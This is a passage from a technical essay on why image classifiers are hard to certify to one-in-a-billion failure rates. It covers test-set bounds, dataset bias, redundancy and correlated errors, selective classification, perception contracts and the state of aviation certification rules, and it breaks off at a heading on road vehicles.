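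Kalra and Paddock imagined a fleet of 100 cars driving day and night, which would need 12.5 years to cover 275 million miles, the shortest of the three distances for deaths. Real fleets have accumulated miles faster. By September 2026, Waymo's robotaxis had covered almost that distance, 271 million miles, without a driver (Loupia, 2026, *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles parcourus*). But the first row applies only if no fatal crash occurred in those miles and the cars at the end of the period were no more dangerous than those at the beginning. Most of the evidence also came too late to inform the decision to let the cars carry passengers.

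Mileage of this order is enough to measure more common events. Waymo calculates that its cars had 841 fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had over the same distance. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) reports an independent study of roughly 50 million miles, which found 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for people. Those rates imply about 64 crashes for Waymo and 200 for people over that distance, a difference that chance alone is very unlikely to produce. But a low crash rate is only indirect evidence about deaths, because fatal crashes may have different causes from other crashes.

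### Guarantees from a held-out test set

Researchers usually test a classifier on images they kept out of its training. If the test images are a random sample of those the classifier will meet, Hoeffding's inequality limits how misleading the result can be:

probability that measured and true error differ by ε or more ≤ 2e^(−2nε²)

By Hoeffding's inequality, a test set of about 1.8 million independently drawn images is enough to estimate a classifier's error rate to within 0.1 percentage points with 95 percent confidence. For ImageNet's 50,000 validation images, the inequality guarantees only a margin of about 0.6 percentage points either way.

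Hoeffding's inequality holds whatever the error rate, which makes it wasteful when the rate is low. For a classifier that is wrong on about 3 percent of images, a standard approximation gives the same margin of 0.001 with around 112,000 images. If the classifier makes no mistakes in the test at all, the rule of three needs far fewer:

| Margin or upper limit | Random images by Hoeffding's inequality | Random images if the classifier makes no mistakes |
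|---|---|---|
| One in a thousand | 1.8 million | 3,000 |
| One in a million | 1.8 × 10¹² | 3 million |
| One in a billion | 1.8 × 10¹⁸ | 3 billion |

A carefully built test set can support a claim of one error in a million images if the classifier is good enough, the labels are correct, and the images are independent. Consecutive images from one camera are not independent.

The guarantee also applies only if the developers chose the classifier without looking at the test results. If they try 1,000 classifiers and keep the one with the best score, that score probably overstates its accuracy. Extending the guarantee to all 1,000 at once raises the number of images needed from 1.8 million to 5.3 million.

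### Why bounds from model complexity are looser

Training makes the same sort of choice among far more options. A network with a million parameters, each stored as 32 bits, has 2^32,000,000 possible settings, and training picks one after seeing the examples. The simplest way to guarantee the network's error from the training examples alone is to use a bound that holds for every setting at once. By the same arithmetic, a margin of 0.001 then takes about 11 trillion examples. A held-out test needs six million times fewer, because its bound has to hold only for the finished network, and the network's size doesn't enter the formula.

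Bounds based on the VC dimension don't require counting a classifier's possible parameter settings, but they must still hold for the worst setting, even if training on real photographs would never produce it. In *Machine Learning in Certified Systems*, a white paper by engineers from companies such as Airbus and Renault, Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues (2021) calculate that a classifier with a VC dimension of 100,000 needs around 10¹⁵ examples to guarantee that its true error exceeds its training error by no more than 10⁻⁵. They call the approach theoretically correct but practically intractable.

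Kaindl and Kramer (2020), in *Towards Probability-based Safety Verification of Systems with Components from Machine Learning*, propose using upper bounds on a classifier's error to estimate how often the whole system will fail dangerously. If the bound was too high, developers would add training data, especially unusual cases, and recompute it. Kaindl and Kramer concede that the classical bounds don't work for deep networks and that newer ones are still off by orders of magnitude. The newer bounds do tend to rank networks in the right order, which helps in choosing between them. Kaindl and Kramer also acknowledge that the bounds assume training and test cases come from the same distribution, and that deliberately adding unusual cases can break this assumption.

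### Test sets are not random samples of the world

Goldman and Tsotsos argue that even the held-out guarantees rest on assumptions that are too strong. People who build an image dataset choose the classes, often decide how many pictures each should have, and then find the pictures with search engines or take their own. Pollsters call this quota sampling, and it gives poorer results than random sampling. A dataset collected from the web also can't include pictures that nobody has put online.

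To show how much this matters, they use a formula from survey statistics for the error of a measured accuracy:

expected squared error = average ρ² × (N − 1)/n × (1 − n/N) × σ²

The error in a test set's estimate of accuracy depends on ρ, the correlation between whether an image is in the test set and whether the classifier gets it right. In a random sample, the average of ρ² is 1/(N − 1), where N is the number of images the classifier could be given, so the error shrinks as the test set grows. For other samples nobody knows ρ, and in the worst case the error can be as large as the variance of the classifier's correctness from image to image, whatever the size of the test set. Goldman and Tsotsos calculate that if ρ² were 0.01, a test set with half of all possible images would be no more accurate than a random sample of 100. They conclude that larger datasets will not help.

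Both calculations are weaker than they look. The first gives only an upper limit on the error, not the error of any actual test set. The second uses a correlation that no real test set could have. A billion images out of 10²⁰ could not have a ρ² above about 10⁻¹¹ under the limit that Goldman and Tsotsos cite, so their estimate that testers would need 5 × 10¹⁹ images has little practical meaning.

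Their main point doesn't depend on either calculation. More images from the same source reduce the random error in the estimated error rate, but not the bias. Suppose the source omits a kind of scene that makes up one in 10 million of the scenes a car encounters, and the classifier fails on half of them. Its true error rate is then at least one in 20 million, 50 times the limit of one in a billion, and no number of further images from that source would reveal those failures. The bias can also be much larger. The drop in accuracy on ImageNetV2 was several times the margin that Hoeffding's inequality allows, although different labelling probably explains some of it.

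The claim goes too far if a larger dataset includes images from new sources. Adding night scenes to a test set of daytime pictures brings the measured accuracy closer to the true accuracy for a car that drives at night, even if it never removes all the bias.

Goldman and Tsotsos also allow an exception. A hospital can collect every X-ray it takes in a year, and if its X-rays change little from year to year, the collection is effectively a random sample of future ones. The test result applies to that hospital, and extending it to others requires further assumptions. Goldman and Tsotsos treat such cases as rare, but anyone who already operates a classifier can sample the inputs it receives. For example, a robotaxi company can pick random moments from its own recordings, have people label them, and estimate its error rate on the roads it serves.

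Random sampling makes the arithmetic valid but doesn't reduce the amount of testing required. If a hospital took 100,000 X-rays in a year and the classifier made no mistakes, the rule of three would support a claim of at most three errors in 100,000. The company would still need three billion failure-free hours to support a claim of at most one failure per billion hours, and it would need a new sample for a new city.

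### Prior evidence

One reply is that testers never start from nothing. They know how a system was built and how similar ones performed, and Bayesian statistics can combine this knowledge with the test results. Littlewood and Strigini give the probability that a program will run for another t hours after t₀ hours without a failure:

((b + t₀) / (b + t₀ + t))^a

The numbers a and b represent the assessor's beliefs before testing. One common way to represent complete ignorance is to set a to 1 and b to 0. The formula then gives a program that has not failed in testing an even chance of running for the same length of time again without failing. An even chance of a billion more failure-free hours therefore requires a billion hours of failure-free testing. If a stays at 1, a positive b counts as b extra hours of failure-free running. An assessor who wants an even chance of a million failure-free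 hours after only 1,000 hours of testing therefore needs a prior belief equivalent to the other 999,000 hours.

It's hard to justify belief in a very low error rate by pointing to a good development record. If a development method has succeeded on all n earlier projects, and nothing else is known about it, the probability that it succeeds on the next is (n + 1)/(n + 2). After ten successes this is about 92 percent, far too low to support a claim of one in a billion. The calculation also assumes that the new project resembles the old ones, and Littlewood and Strigini knew of no good way to measure this similarity for software. They found that adding a good development record to a long clean test increases confidence, but not dramatically. More than three decades later, in *Undependable dependability claims, and the regulators' plight* (2025), Strigini observes that expensive analyses claiming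 that accidents are as improbable as required are often wrong.

An assessor might reasonably assign some probability to a very simple program having no faults, and a test without failures would increase that probability. The assessor can hardly reason this way about a learned classifier that has already made mistakes on its test images.

### Simulation and exposure data

Rare-event simulation, as in O'Kelly and colleagues' highway experiments, speeds up estimates of crash probability, and computers can run many simulations at once. Billions of simulated hours may therefore be feasible, but they measure the failure rate only in the simulator. A simulator that never shows a certain kind of glare produces another biased sample, and checking that it gets one-in-a-billion events right would require the same real-world data that simulation was supposed to replace. Kalra and Paddock recommend simulation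 and other methods alongside road tests, but they expect some uncertainty to remain when the cars go on sale.

If engineers know how often a detector fails on each kind of road, they can use records of how much a car drives on each to predict the total failure rate for a new mix of roads without repeating every test. In an example from Delseny and colleagues, a detector fails on one obstacle in 1,000. It fails 0.06 times an hour in a city with one obstacle a minute, and 0.001 times an hour in the countryside with one obstacle an hour. A car that spends a tenth of its time in the city and the rest in the countryside has about 0.007 failures an hour.

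Such records also show where testing would be most useful. If all the danger lay in 1 percent of driving hours, testers could test only those hours and would need 30 million instead of three billion, which a large fleet could manage. But the saving depends on knowing that the other 99 percent are safe, and showing that by testing would take about three billion hours.

### Proof instead of testing

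Formal verification proves mathematically what a program will do, and one proof can cover more inputs than anyone could test. For image classifiers, most existing methods prove that changing a given picture by less than a certain amount will not alter the answer.

Large networks make exact proofs difficult. The most common unit in a network outputs either zero or its input, so each unit can be in one of two states. A verifier may have to check every combination of states, and 300 units have about 10⁹⁰. Verifiers can rule out many combinations early, or use approximations that handle larger networks but often fail to prove things that are true. Even on CIFAR-10's small images, the best certified accuracy was below 63 percent in 2023.

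A proof also needs an exact statement of what the classifier should do, which is a harder problem than making verifiers faster. Delseny and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with pedestrians. One dictionary defines a pedestrian as a person going on foot, which leaves out people in wheelchairs. Replacing "pedestrian" with "person" still leaves the question of how to define a person in terms of pixels. A proof that small changes to a picture do not change the classifier's answer avoids this question, but the answer may be wrong for the original and every altered version. Goldman and Tsotsos add that such proofs cover only small changes to particular pictures, not everything a camera might see. Littlewood and Strigini similarly argued that a proof about ordinary software applies to a formal description of the program and its surroundings, which may not match the real world.

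### A flawless classifier would face the same test

The rule of three depends only on the number of trials and the number of failures, so it applies regardless of why a classifier makes errors. Even a classifier that never failed would need three billion hours of testing to show a failure rate below one per billion hours.

If the inputs don't contain enough information to determine the answer, better sensors might lower the error, but the makers would have to test the new system from the beginning. They would also have to start again after improving the data or methods, because each change produces a new classifier with no test record. Correcting the labels would make the measurements more accurate but wouldn't enlarge the sample. If rare cases are the main cause of error, the test is even less informative, because a sample that lacks a dangerous kind of scene can't show how the classifier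 handles it.

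## Whether a safe system needs a near-perfect classifier

The limit of one failure in a billion hours applies to a whole system, and a system can tolerate errors in its parts. It can take several readings before acting, compare sensors, discard low-confidence classifications, or keep enough distance from danger that a small error does no harm. If these measures worked well enough, a classifier stuck at 97 percent might be sufficient, and its makers would only have to demonstrate that figure. All of these measures rely on assumptions about when errors occur and whether they occur together.

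### From a safety objective to an error rate per image

Pai (2025), in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, works through an example from aviation. An aircraft is taxiing, and a neural network searches images from a forward-facing camera for the "No Entry" signs that mark restricted areas. If it finds one, the system warns the crew. The calculation has four steps:

1. A missing warning counts as a minor failure, because the pilots are watching for the signs themselves and the system is only a backup. A minor failure may occur once in 1,000 flight hours.
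2. A fault tree, which is a diagram of how component failures combine into a system failure, divides this allowance among the parts. Missed signs get 4 × 10⁻⁴ per flight. An average flight passes two signs, so Pai halves the figure to 2 × 10⁻⁴ per taxi operation, or one missed sign in 5,000.
3. The system examines 12 images on each approach and confirms a sign if the network finds it in at least six. It therefore misses the sign only when the network fails on seven or more.
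4. If every image has the same independent probability p of a miss, then:

chance of missing the sign = sum over m from 7 to 12 of C(12, m) × pᵐ × (1 − p)^(12 − m)

C(12, m) is the number of ways to choose m of the 12 images. The result reaches the limit when p is about 0.124, and Pai sets the requirement at 0.1 to leave a margin. At 0.1, the system misses about one sign in 20,000. A network that fails on one image in ten would therefore be good enough. By Hoeffding's inequality, about 26,400 independent test images would suffice to check its error rate to within half the margin.

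The lenient starting point explains part of this result, but the assumption of independence matters more. By the same formula, a network that missed the sign in 2 percent of images would meet a limit of one in a billion, which is hard to believe when all 12 images show the same sign in the same light.

Pai's figures show how similar the pictures would be. The aircraft taxis at up to 15.4 metres a second and must detect the sign from no more than 85 metres away. The pilot's reaction takes 3 seconds, or 46 metres, and braking takes another 20. About 19 metres remain for recognising the sign, so the images are roughly 1.6 metres apart. Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021), in *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help*, suggest a rule of thumb for cars: images taken less than a metre apart are probably strongly correlated, and images taken 10 metres apart are probably not. By that rule,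 the 12 images are worth perhaps two or three separate looks. The difference is large even though the network fails on 10 percent of images in every row:

| How the 12 images are related | Chance of missing the sign |
|---|---|
| All independent | 1 in 20,000 |
| Two groups of six, each entirely right or entirely wrong | 1 in 100 |
| All right or all wrong together | 1 in 10 |
| Limit | 1 in 5,000 |

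Pai acknowledges that the images are not independent, but replies that the assumption of independence serves only to set the requirements, which engineers must then verify on realistic sequences. This works for the requirement on whole approaches but not for the one on single images, since a network can meet the single-image requirement and still miss one sign in 100. Testers would have to count missed signs. By the rule of three, 15,000 varied approaches without a miss would support the limit. That number is manageable because a missed sign is treated as a minor failure. If it counted as catastrophic, the test would again run to billions.

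Two other assumptions favour the network. Pai assumes that nothing else in view could be mistaken for a No Entry sign, and so leaves out false alarms. Pai concedes that this makes the requirements too optimistic. Confirming a sign after three detections instead of six would reduce misses but make false alarms more likely. The calculation also treats the network's mistakes as random, although the network always gives the same answer to the same image. The probability of a miss depends on the mix of images the aircraft encounters, so it changes at an airport with faded signs.

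### The arithmetic of redundancy

Safety engineers often use two or more channels for the same job. Here a channel is a sensor together with the classifier that interprets its data, and the system fails only if every channel fails at once. For two channels that each fail with a small probability p, Gottschalk and colleagues give the approximation:

chance that both fail ≈ ρp + p²

The correlation ρ is 0 if the failures are independent and 1 if they always coincide. With p at one in a thousand, the results are:

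| Correlation between failures | Both channels fail |
|---|---|
| 0 | Once in 1,000,000 |
| 0.01 | Once in about 90,000 |
| 0.1 | Once in about 10,000 |
| 0.6 | Once in about 1,700 |

Even a correlation of 0.1 makes the pair a hundred times less reliable than independent channels would be, because when one channel fails, the other has about a 10 percent chance of failing too, instead of 0.1 percent. Correlation also reduces the benefit of improving each channel. If each becomes ten times more reliable and the correlation stays the same, the pair improves about tenfold, whereas an independent pair would improve a hundredfold.

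Engineers call it common-cause failure when several supposedly independent components fail together for a shared reason. It also limits how much redundancy can reduce testing. Gottschalk and colleagues estimated that it would take 1.5 trillion labelled images, in the most favourable case, to show that a car's perception is much safer than a human driver. With two independent channels, engineers could test each one separately against a far looser limit, and 52 million images would be enough. A correlation of just 0.01 between the channels raises that number to about 37 billion.

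The researchers also calculated that showing that the correlation is low takes about as many images as testing the whole system directly. Butler and Finelli had encountered the same problem with backup programs.

### How often separately trained networks fail together

Changing a network's design has little effect on which images it gets wrong. Meding, Schulze Buschoff and colleagues (2021), in *Trivial or impossible*, trained 13 networks on ImageNet, varying the architecture, the training procedure and the random starting values. They measured error consistency, which is 0 if two networks fail on the same images no more often than chance and 1 if they fail on exactly the same ones. Error consistency stayed around 0.7 whatever they changed. All 13 networks failed on 14.3 percent of the validation images. The networks were right 69 percent of the time on average, so if their errors had been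 independent, all 13 would have failed on fewer than one image in a million.

The researchers then compared 11 published models chosen to be as different as possible and found that 11.5 percent of images were misclassified by at least ten of them. When they removed the images that nearly every model got right or nearly every model got wrong, the consistency dropped close to zero for many pairs of models. The models' errors apparently coincide because the same images are hard for all of them. An earlier study, *Beyond accuracy* (2020), found that the errors of 16 ImageNet networks coincided more than those of different people, with a consistency of up to 0.793.

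Wrong labels inflate these figures, because every good classifier is marked wrong on a mislabelled image. Meding and colleagues checked for label errors with Northcutt's software and concluded that they explain little. But Volkov and colleagues have since found about twice as many wrong labels in the same images as Northcutt's workers confirmed, so some of the "impossible" images may be mislabelled. Such errors in the test labels would not cause failures in a car that relies on two networks.

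Training two networks on different data does more to keep them from failing on the same inputs than giving them different architectures does. In Gottschalk and colleagues' experiments with small networks, the failures of two networks trained on the same CIFAR-10 pictures had a correlation of 0.73 or 0.74, even when the architectures differed. Training them on separate halves of the data lowered the correlation to about 0.65. For handwritten letters, it fell from 0.71 to about 0.58. *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision* (2021) also found that retraining a network on a version of ImageNet with altered textures changed its errors more than switching to another architecture did.

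Gontijo-Lopes, Dauphin and Cubuk (2021), in *No One Representation to Rule Them All*, found the same order among 82 models. Errors overlapped most between networks that differed only in their starting values, and least between networks trained on different large datasets. Their best example combines an ordinary ImageNet network (76.5 percent accuracy) with one trained on captioned pictures from the web (75.5 percent). Together they reached 83.4 percent, a large gain by the field's standards, but one that removes less than a third of the first network's errors.

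A quite different kind of algorithm might do better. Li, Sarna and Lin (2025) found in *Quantifying Correlations of Machine Learning Models* that on CIFAR-10 the errors of networks normally used for photographs correlated only weakly with those of other methods, such as random forests. But they trained each model on only 2,000 pictures and did not try to make it accurate. Weak models make many mistakes for reasons specific to each model, so the result is little evidence about two channels that both work well.

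Gottschalk and colleagues also tried to train networks to fail on different pictures by penalizing shared mistakes. A strong penalty cut the correlation between the networks' errors to below 0.3 but reduced average accuracy on letters from over 91 percent to about 72 percent. The two networks worked best together with a mild penalty, at a correlation of around 0.5.

The lowest correlation without such a loss came from giving the networks different views. Five networks each saw three-dimensional digits from a different angle, and their failures had an average correlation of about 0.25. At that level, two channels that each fail once in a thousand would fail together about once in 4,000. Real cameras and radars differ much more than two views of a digit, so a second kind of sensor can probably help more than this experiment suggests. The networks were also right only 70 to 82 percent of the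 time.

None of these experiments involved channels as accurate as a car would need, and correlation may change as accuracy improves. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025), the largest recent study of the question, compared 71 language models on multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time, against 33 percent if they had picked wrong answers at random, and pairs of more accurate models agreed more often. Errors in the answer key would produce the same pattern, and the measure does not show how often two models are wrong together. Because the study tested only language models, its results are a reason for caution about accurate vision models but not evidence about them.

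### Letting the classifier decline

Selective classification lets a classifier decline to answer when its confidence is low. The classifier gives each input a confidence score and answers only if the score is at or above a threshold. Coverage is the share of inputs that get an answer. Raising the threshold lowers coverage and normally raises accuracy on the remaining answers.

Zoppi, Ceccarelli and Bondavalli (2023) explain in *Ensembling Uncertainty Measures to Improve Safety of Black-Box Classifiers* that blocking a classifier's suspicious answers helps safety because the rest of the system can easily notice a missing answer and react, while a wrong answer looks like any other. They built a "safety wrapper" that does this using up to nine measures of uncertainty, such as whether a second classifier agrees and whether similar inputs get the same label. In their tests, it caught a large share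 of the errors, and in some cases all of them.

A wrapper also blocks correct answers. Suppose a classifier is right on 9,700 of 10,000 images, and a wrapper blocks 270 of its 300 mistakes along with 5 percent of its correct answers. Only 30 mistakes get through, a tenth as many as before, but the wrapper blocks 755 answers in total, or one in 13. In a car that classifies ten images a second, it would block an answer every 1.3 seconds on average. A hospital can send such cases to a doctor, but a car on a motorway cannot brake every time, so it needs a safe way to continue without an answer.

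Rabanser and Papernot (2025), in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, compared real selective classifiers with an ideal one that ranks every correct answer above every wrong one. If a classifier is right on 90 percent of inputs, the ideal version can answer 90 percent of them without a single mistake. At a higher coverage c, it has to accept some mistakes, and its accuracy is 0.9/c. The researchers proved that the shortfall from this ideal is at most the sum of five parts:

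| Part of the shortfall | What can reduce it |
|---|---|
| Ambiguous inputs or unreliable labels | Repeated labelling, where the labels are at fault |
| A model too simple for the task | A larger model |
| Confidence scores that rank answers in the wrong order | Several networks together, or scores based on richer features |
| Chance variation in a small test set | More test data |
| Imperfect training and distribution shift | Better training, or adaptation to the new conditions |

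The first part is less of a problem for safety than it looks, because a classifier can decline to classify ambiguous images. In the earlier example, 1 percent of images show a dark smudge that could be a person or a post, and the best classifier is right 99.7 percent of the time. Declining only the 0.3 percent it gets wrong would require distinguishing the smudges that are people from those that are posts. A real classifier can instead decline all the smudges and answer the other 99 percent without error, provided it has learned from its training data that smudges are ambiguous. This gives up correct answers on 0.7 percent of images.

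The order of the scores matters most for the third part. Many developers adjust a network's confidence after training so that answers given with 80 percent confidence are right 80 percent of the time. If the adjustment lowers every score but keeps their order, the classifier still gives the same answers first. In tests on CIFAR-100, a benchmark with 100 classes, the most common adjustment made the percentages more accurate but hardly reduced the shortfall. Averaging five separately trained networks reduced it most, because averaging changed the order.

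Even perfect ordering would not remove the need for testing, since the rule of three applies to accepted answers too.

### Confidence on unfamiliar inputs

Declining to classify an input works only if the classifier is unsure when it is wrong, and this is least reliable for inputs unlike its training data. Zoppi and colleagues cite a mathematical result that networks of one common type "produce almost always high confidence predictions far away from the training data". Once an input is far enough from the training data, such a network's scores change linearly as the input moves further in the same direction. If the score for "post" rises faster than the score for "person", the difference keeps growing, and the confidence approaches 100 percent. The result applies to inputs very far from the training data, and a strange road scene may not be that far away.

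Experiments with milder changes gave similar results. Rabanser and Papernot tested selective classifiers on pictures with increasing amounts of artificial damage, and on tissue images from a hospital that had supplied none of the training data. The shortfall from the ideal grew with the damage and was also larger for the new hospital. The classifiers no longer declined the hard cases and became what the researchers call "over-confidently wrong".

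A second network may not catch these mistakes. When Gottschalk and colleagues sorted pictures by how confident two networks were, the correlation between the networks' failures was 0.45 or less among the least certain eighth of the pictures and close to 1 among the most certain. Confident failures are presumably few, and some may come from wrong labels, which would make both networks appear to fail together. But if the pattern holds for real mistakes, the errors that a confidence threshold misses are also the ones a second network is most likely to miss. Multiplying the two improvements would then greatly overstate the safety of a system that uses both.

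### Perception contracts

Many control systems do not need an exact answer. A car that misjudges its position in the lane by ten centimetres is still in the lane. A perception contract makes this tolerance precise. For every true state of the vehicle, such as its position and speed, the contract lists the set of estimates that the perception system may produce. Miao, Darir and Mitra (2026), in *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety*, define it by two conditions:

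- **Conformance:** in the stated environment, the actual estimate always lies within the permitted set.
- **Correctness:** whichever permitted estimate the controller receives, its response keeps the vehicle within a chosen set of safe states.

If both conditions hold and the vehicle starts in a safe state, every later state is also safe. The proof does not depend on the network's average accuracy. A network may satisfy the contract even if it is always slightly wrong, but occasionally missing a car may violate the contract even if the network is nearly always exact.

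Engineers can prove correctness from the controller and the physics of the vehicle. Deriving a perception contract also shows where perception has to be good. *Refining Perception Contracts* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2023) applied the method to aircraft landings and to a drone flying through gates. It identified conditions under which the landing is safe and others, such as a low sun, that might make it unsafe.

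The true state is unknown while the vehicle is moving, so Miao and colleagues inverted the contract. Their method takes an estimate, lists the true states that could have produced it, and acts as if the most dangerous one were real. If a blurred image is compatible with a car 20 or 40 metres ahead, the controller brakes as if the car were 20 metres away. *Learning-based Inverse Perception Contracts and Applications* (2023) had described a similar approach, which learns to predict the error of each estimate.

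Miao and colleagues tested the method on simulated driving in 54 scenarios, which combined three roads, six kinds of weather and three controllers. Every scenario ended safely with perfect perception, but 45 ended in a collision or lane departure when two standard networks were used to find vehicles and lanes. These were all the scenarios in the five kinds of bad weather, which the researchers had chosen to be extreme. The correction made 33 of the 45 safe, and the corrected drives took 2.8 percent longer on average than drives with perfect perception.

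This is good evidence that a system can be much safer than its classifier, because both sets of drives used the same networks and differed only in how the networks' answers were used. But safety still depended on a learned component being reliable. In all 12 remaining failures, the true state was outside the list of possible states, so conformance had failed. The researchers had to learn that list from about 5,000 examples, and on new data it contained the true state only 91.2 percent of the time. *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* (2025) points out that a contract gives no measure of safety when the perception system violates it.

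Engineers can make errors more likely to stay within the permitted set by including larger errors in it, but the controller then has to be safe for all of them, so the car drives more slowly or stops more often. They must still show by testing that errors outside the set are rare enough, however wide it is. The method helps most when ordinary errors are frequent and large errors are very rare.

Acting on the most dangerous possibility also works only if the response is safe under the other possibilities. That is a reasonable assumption when following a car, because braking for a vehicle 20 metres ahead is normally also safe if the vehicle is 40 metres ahead. It is less reasonable for steering, because if the car might be near either edge of its lane, steering away from one edge takes it towards the other.

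### Weighing an error by its effect on the planned motion

Some monitors assess a perception error by how much it affects the danger of the vehicle's planned path. Suppose the camera and the laser scanner give conflicting readings of a parked car. The monitor builds a second plausible version of the scene, with the doubtful object present or in a different place, and calculates how dangerous the planned path would be in each version. If the path is about as safe in both, the vehicle continues. If a collision is much more likely in the second version, the vehicle slows down or stops. Confusing a van with a lorry on the far side of the road then has no effect, but misplacing a cyclist by a metre may trigger braking.

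This makes declining less disruptive. A classifier could be unsure about one image in 13 without stopping the car each time, because most doubtful objects are nowhere near the car's path. Engineers can then set the confidence threshold higher and catch more mistakes. In the earlier formula for dangerous failures per hour, such a monitor reduces the share of errors that lead to danger and leaves the error rate unchanged.

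But the monitor needs some sign that perception has failed before it can generate an alternative interpretation. If every channel misses a pedestrian and reports full confidence, there is no disagreement to trigger a check. The risk calculation also depends on predictions of how other road users will move, and those often come from learned models too.

### Which causes of error the channels share

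How much redundancy helps depends on why the classifier fails. If the image is ambiguous, a second network on the same camera cannot resolve the ambiguity, because it receives the same image. A different sensor can resolve it, for the same reason that extra independent readings lowered the minimum error in the earlier example of pedestrians and posts. *Causal Bayesian Networks for Data-driven Safety Analysis of Complex Systems* (2025) describes a hypothetical car with two different sensors, using invented but realistic data. One sensor has trouble with hidden or small objects, and the other with dense traffic or distant objects. The benefit disappears where both have difficulty. For example, a pedestrian behind a parked van may be undetectable by any sensor on the car.

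Rare cases are harder, because even different sensors can share a gap in their training data. If a carmaker trains its camera and radar classifiers on recordings from the same drives, any kind of scene missing from those drives is new to both. Suppose each classifier fails once in a thousand cases, and a tenth of those failures come from such scenes, on which both always fail. Both then fail together at least once in 10,000 cases, however independent their other failures are. Adding a third or fourth classifier trained on the same drives would not lower that figure if it failed on the same scenes. Collecting the training data separately would help, as the experiments with different datasets suggest, but if both fleets avoid snow, neither dataset will include it.

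Both channels can also learn the same mistakes from their labels. This happens when one team labels the data for both channels by the same mistaken rule, or when developers use the camera classifier's outputs to label the radar data.

A system can avoid shared training data by using a channel that does not learn. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) pairs learned perception with a safety layer that engineers can verify, so that the system tolerates the network's faults at runtime. According to the paper, uncertainty estimates can flag unreliable answers but give no firm guarantee. A simple layer might measure distances and brake for any solid object in the car's path. It would not need to classify the object as a vehicle or a bicycle. The Uber car's perception system kept switching between those classes before the crash in Tempe.

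A safe system may not need a near-perfect classifier for dangers of this kind, although the simple layer has to avoid braking for steam or blowing leaves, and its sensor can also fail. The simple layer helps much less with dangers that depend on what an object means. In Koopman's stop-sign example, a distance sensor can detect the construction worker and the pole, but it cannot determine that the car should wait for the worker's signal.

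## How certification rules and deployed systems deal with the ceiling

Aviation regulators have responded to unreliable classifiers by keeping learned components out of the most dangerous functions. Road regulators now allow cars without a driver, but the manufacturer has to argue that the whole vehicle is safe. Neither group prescribes a maximum error rate for the classifier itself.

### What aviation regulators require

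When Delseny and colleagues published their white paper in March 2021, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) had a plan for AI but no finished guidance. The white paper named two differences between machine learning and ordinary software that matter for certification. A network's behaviour comes mainly from its training data rather than from instructions an engineer can read. Learning is also statistical, whereas ordinary programs are essentially deterministic. The white paper listed seven challenges, including how to estimate the probability of failure, how to specify what the component should do, and how to show that the data are representative. It considered only systems that learn from labelled examples and stop learning before they enter service, to keep the problem manageable. Regulators have started with the same restriction. The white paper covered systems at every level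 of criticality, including the highest, but the rules so far do not.

Aviation grades software by the worst consequence of its failure. Level A covers software whose failure could be catastrophic, B hazardous, C major and D minor. The level determines how thoroughly developers must specify, review and test the software, not how often it may fail. For example, developers trace the code to written requirements and measure how much of it their tests have run. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, explain why an inspector learns little about a neural network from these checks. Nobody can match a network's parameters to individual requirements, and because every input exercises every unit to some degree, a single test case can achieve 100 percent coverage.

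EASA's substitute is "learning assurance", a documented process meant to find and correct errors in how a network was trained. The developer has to:

- describe the conditions in which the system will operate
- set quality requirements for the data, including the labels, and check that the data meet them
- choose performance measures and test the network on independent data
- give quantifiable limits on how much worse the network could do on new inputs
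- show that the network still behaves the same way on the aircraft's own computer

The fourth demand is the hardest to meet. Theoretical guarantees based on training data alone are useless for large networks, so in practice developers will have to rely mainly on a large independent test set. EASA commissioned a research project, MLEAP, to look for workable methods.

EASA's limit on criticality probably does more to address the ceiling than any of these requirements. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that the agency will initially accept learned components only at level C or below. That keeps networks out of functions that are allowed to fail at most once in 10 million or once in a billion flight hours. EASA also refuses to lower a network's level merely because it is one part of a larger system.

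Most of this is still guidance. EASA published its first proposed rules on trustworthy AI in November 2025 (EASA, 2026). *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reports that public comments closed in March 2026 and that the agency had not yet responded to them in September. A second proposal will apply the general rules to particular parts of aviation. In June, EASA also released draft guidance for more ambitious systems, which covers reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error, and operations with no person present.

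SAE International in the United States and EUROCAE in Europe, which write many of the industry's technical standards, are preparing a joint standard, ARP6983 / ED-324. They hope both regulators will accept it as a way to meet their rules, as the regulators already accept the standard for ordinary software. It describes a process much like EASA's. In slides from August 2025, SAE International and EUROCAE (2025) limited the first issue to supervised learning that does not continue in service, and to level C at most. Bezzecchi and colleagues say there was no agreement on guidance for levels A and B. EUROCAE had aimed to publish the standard on 30 June 2026, but its website still listed it as a draft at the end of July.

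The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) works from individual applications. Under its 2024 roadmap, it uses existing rules wherever they suffice, starts with functions of low criticality, and separates "learned" systems, which stay fixed, from "learning" systems, which keep changing. The FAA has criticised the joint standard for concentrating on how developers build a network rather than on the finished network. The criticism is fair, because a team can document every step and still produce a network that fails at dusk. The FAA wants evidence about the finished product, including its expected error, the statistical confidence in its output, and how much a small change in the input alters that output. This comes closest to demanding an error rate, although the applicant proposes the figures for each system.

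### The first candidates for approval

The FAA has agreed on a way to certify at least one neural network, but that network does not interpret images. Collins Aerospace, Cofer's employer, built it to recommend a cruising altitude, replacing a calculation that needed more computing power. Collins and the FAA chose a level D function, in which the network only advises the pilot, who makes the decision. The FAA still required the network to meet all the usual assurance requirements.

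The leading candidate in perception is a system from the Swiss company Daedalean that finds other aircraft in camera images. AIN (2025) reported in June that the company was seeking approval at level C for two versions, PilotEye for aeroplanes and Ailumina Vista for helicopters. The FAA and EASA had completed two of four audits, and AIN expected certification by the end of the year. In October, AOPA, an association of aircraft owners and pilots, wrote that no safety-critical AI technology had yet been certified for civil aviation. Neither the FAA nor EASA appears to have announced such a certification since.

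If PilotEye succeeds, it will show that regulators accept learned perception as an aid to a pilot who is still expected to keep watch outside, but not that a classifier can meet the one-in-a-billion standard.

### Road vehicles

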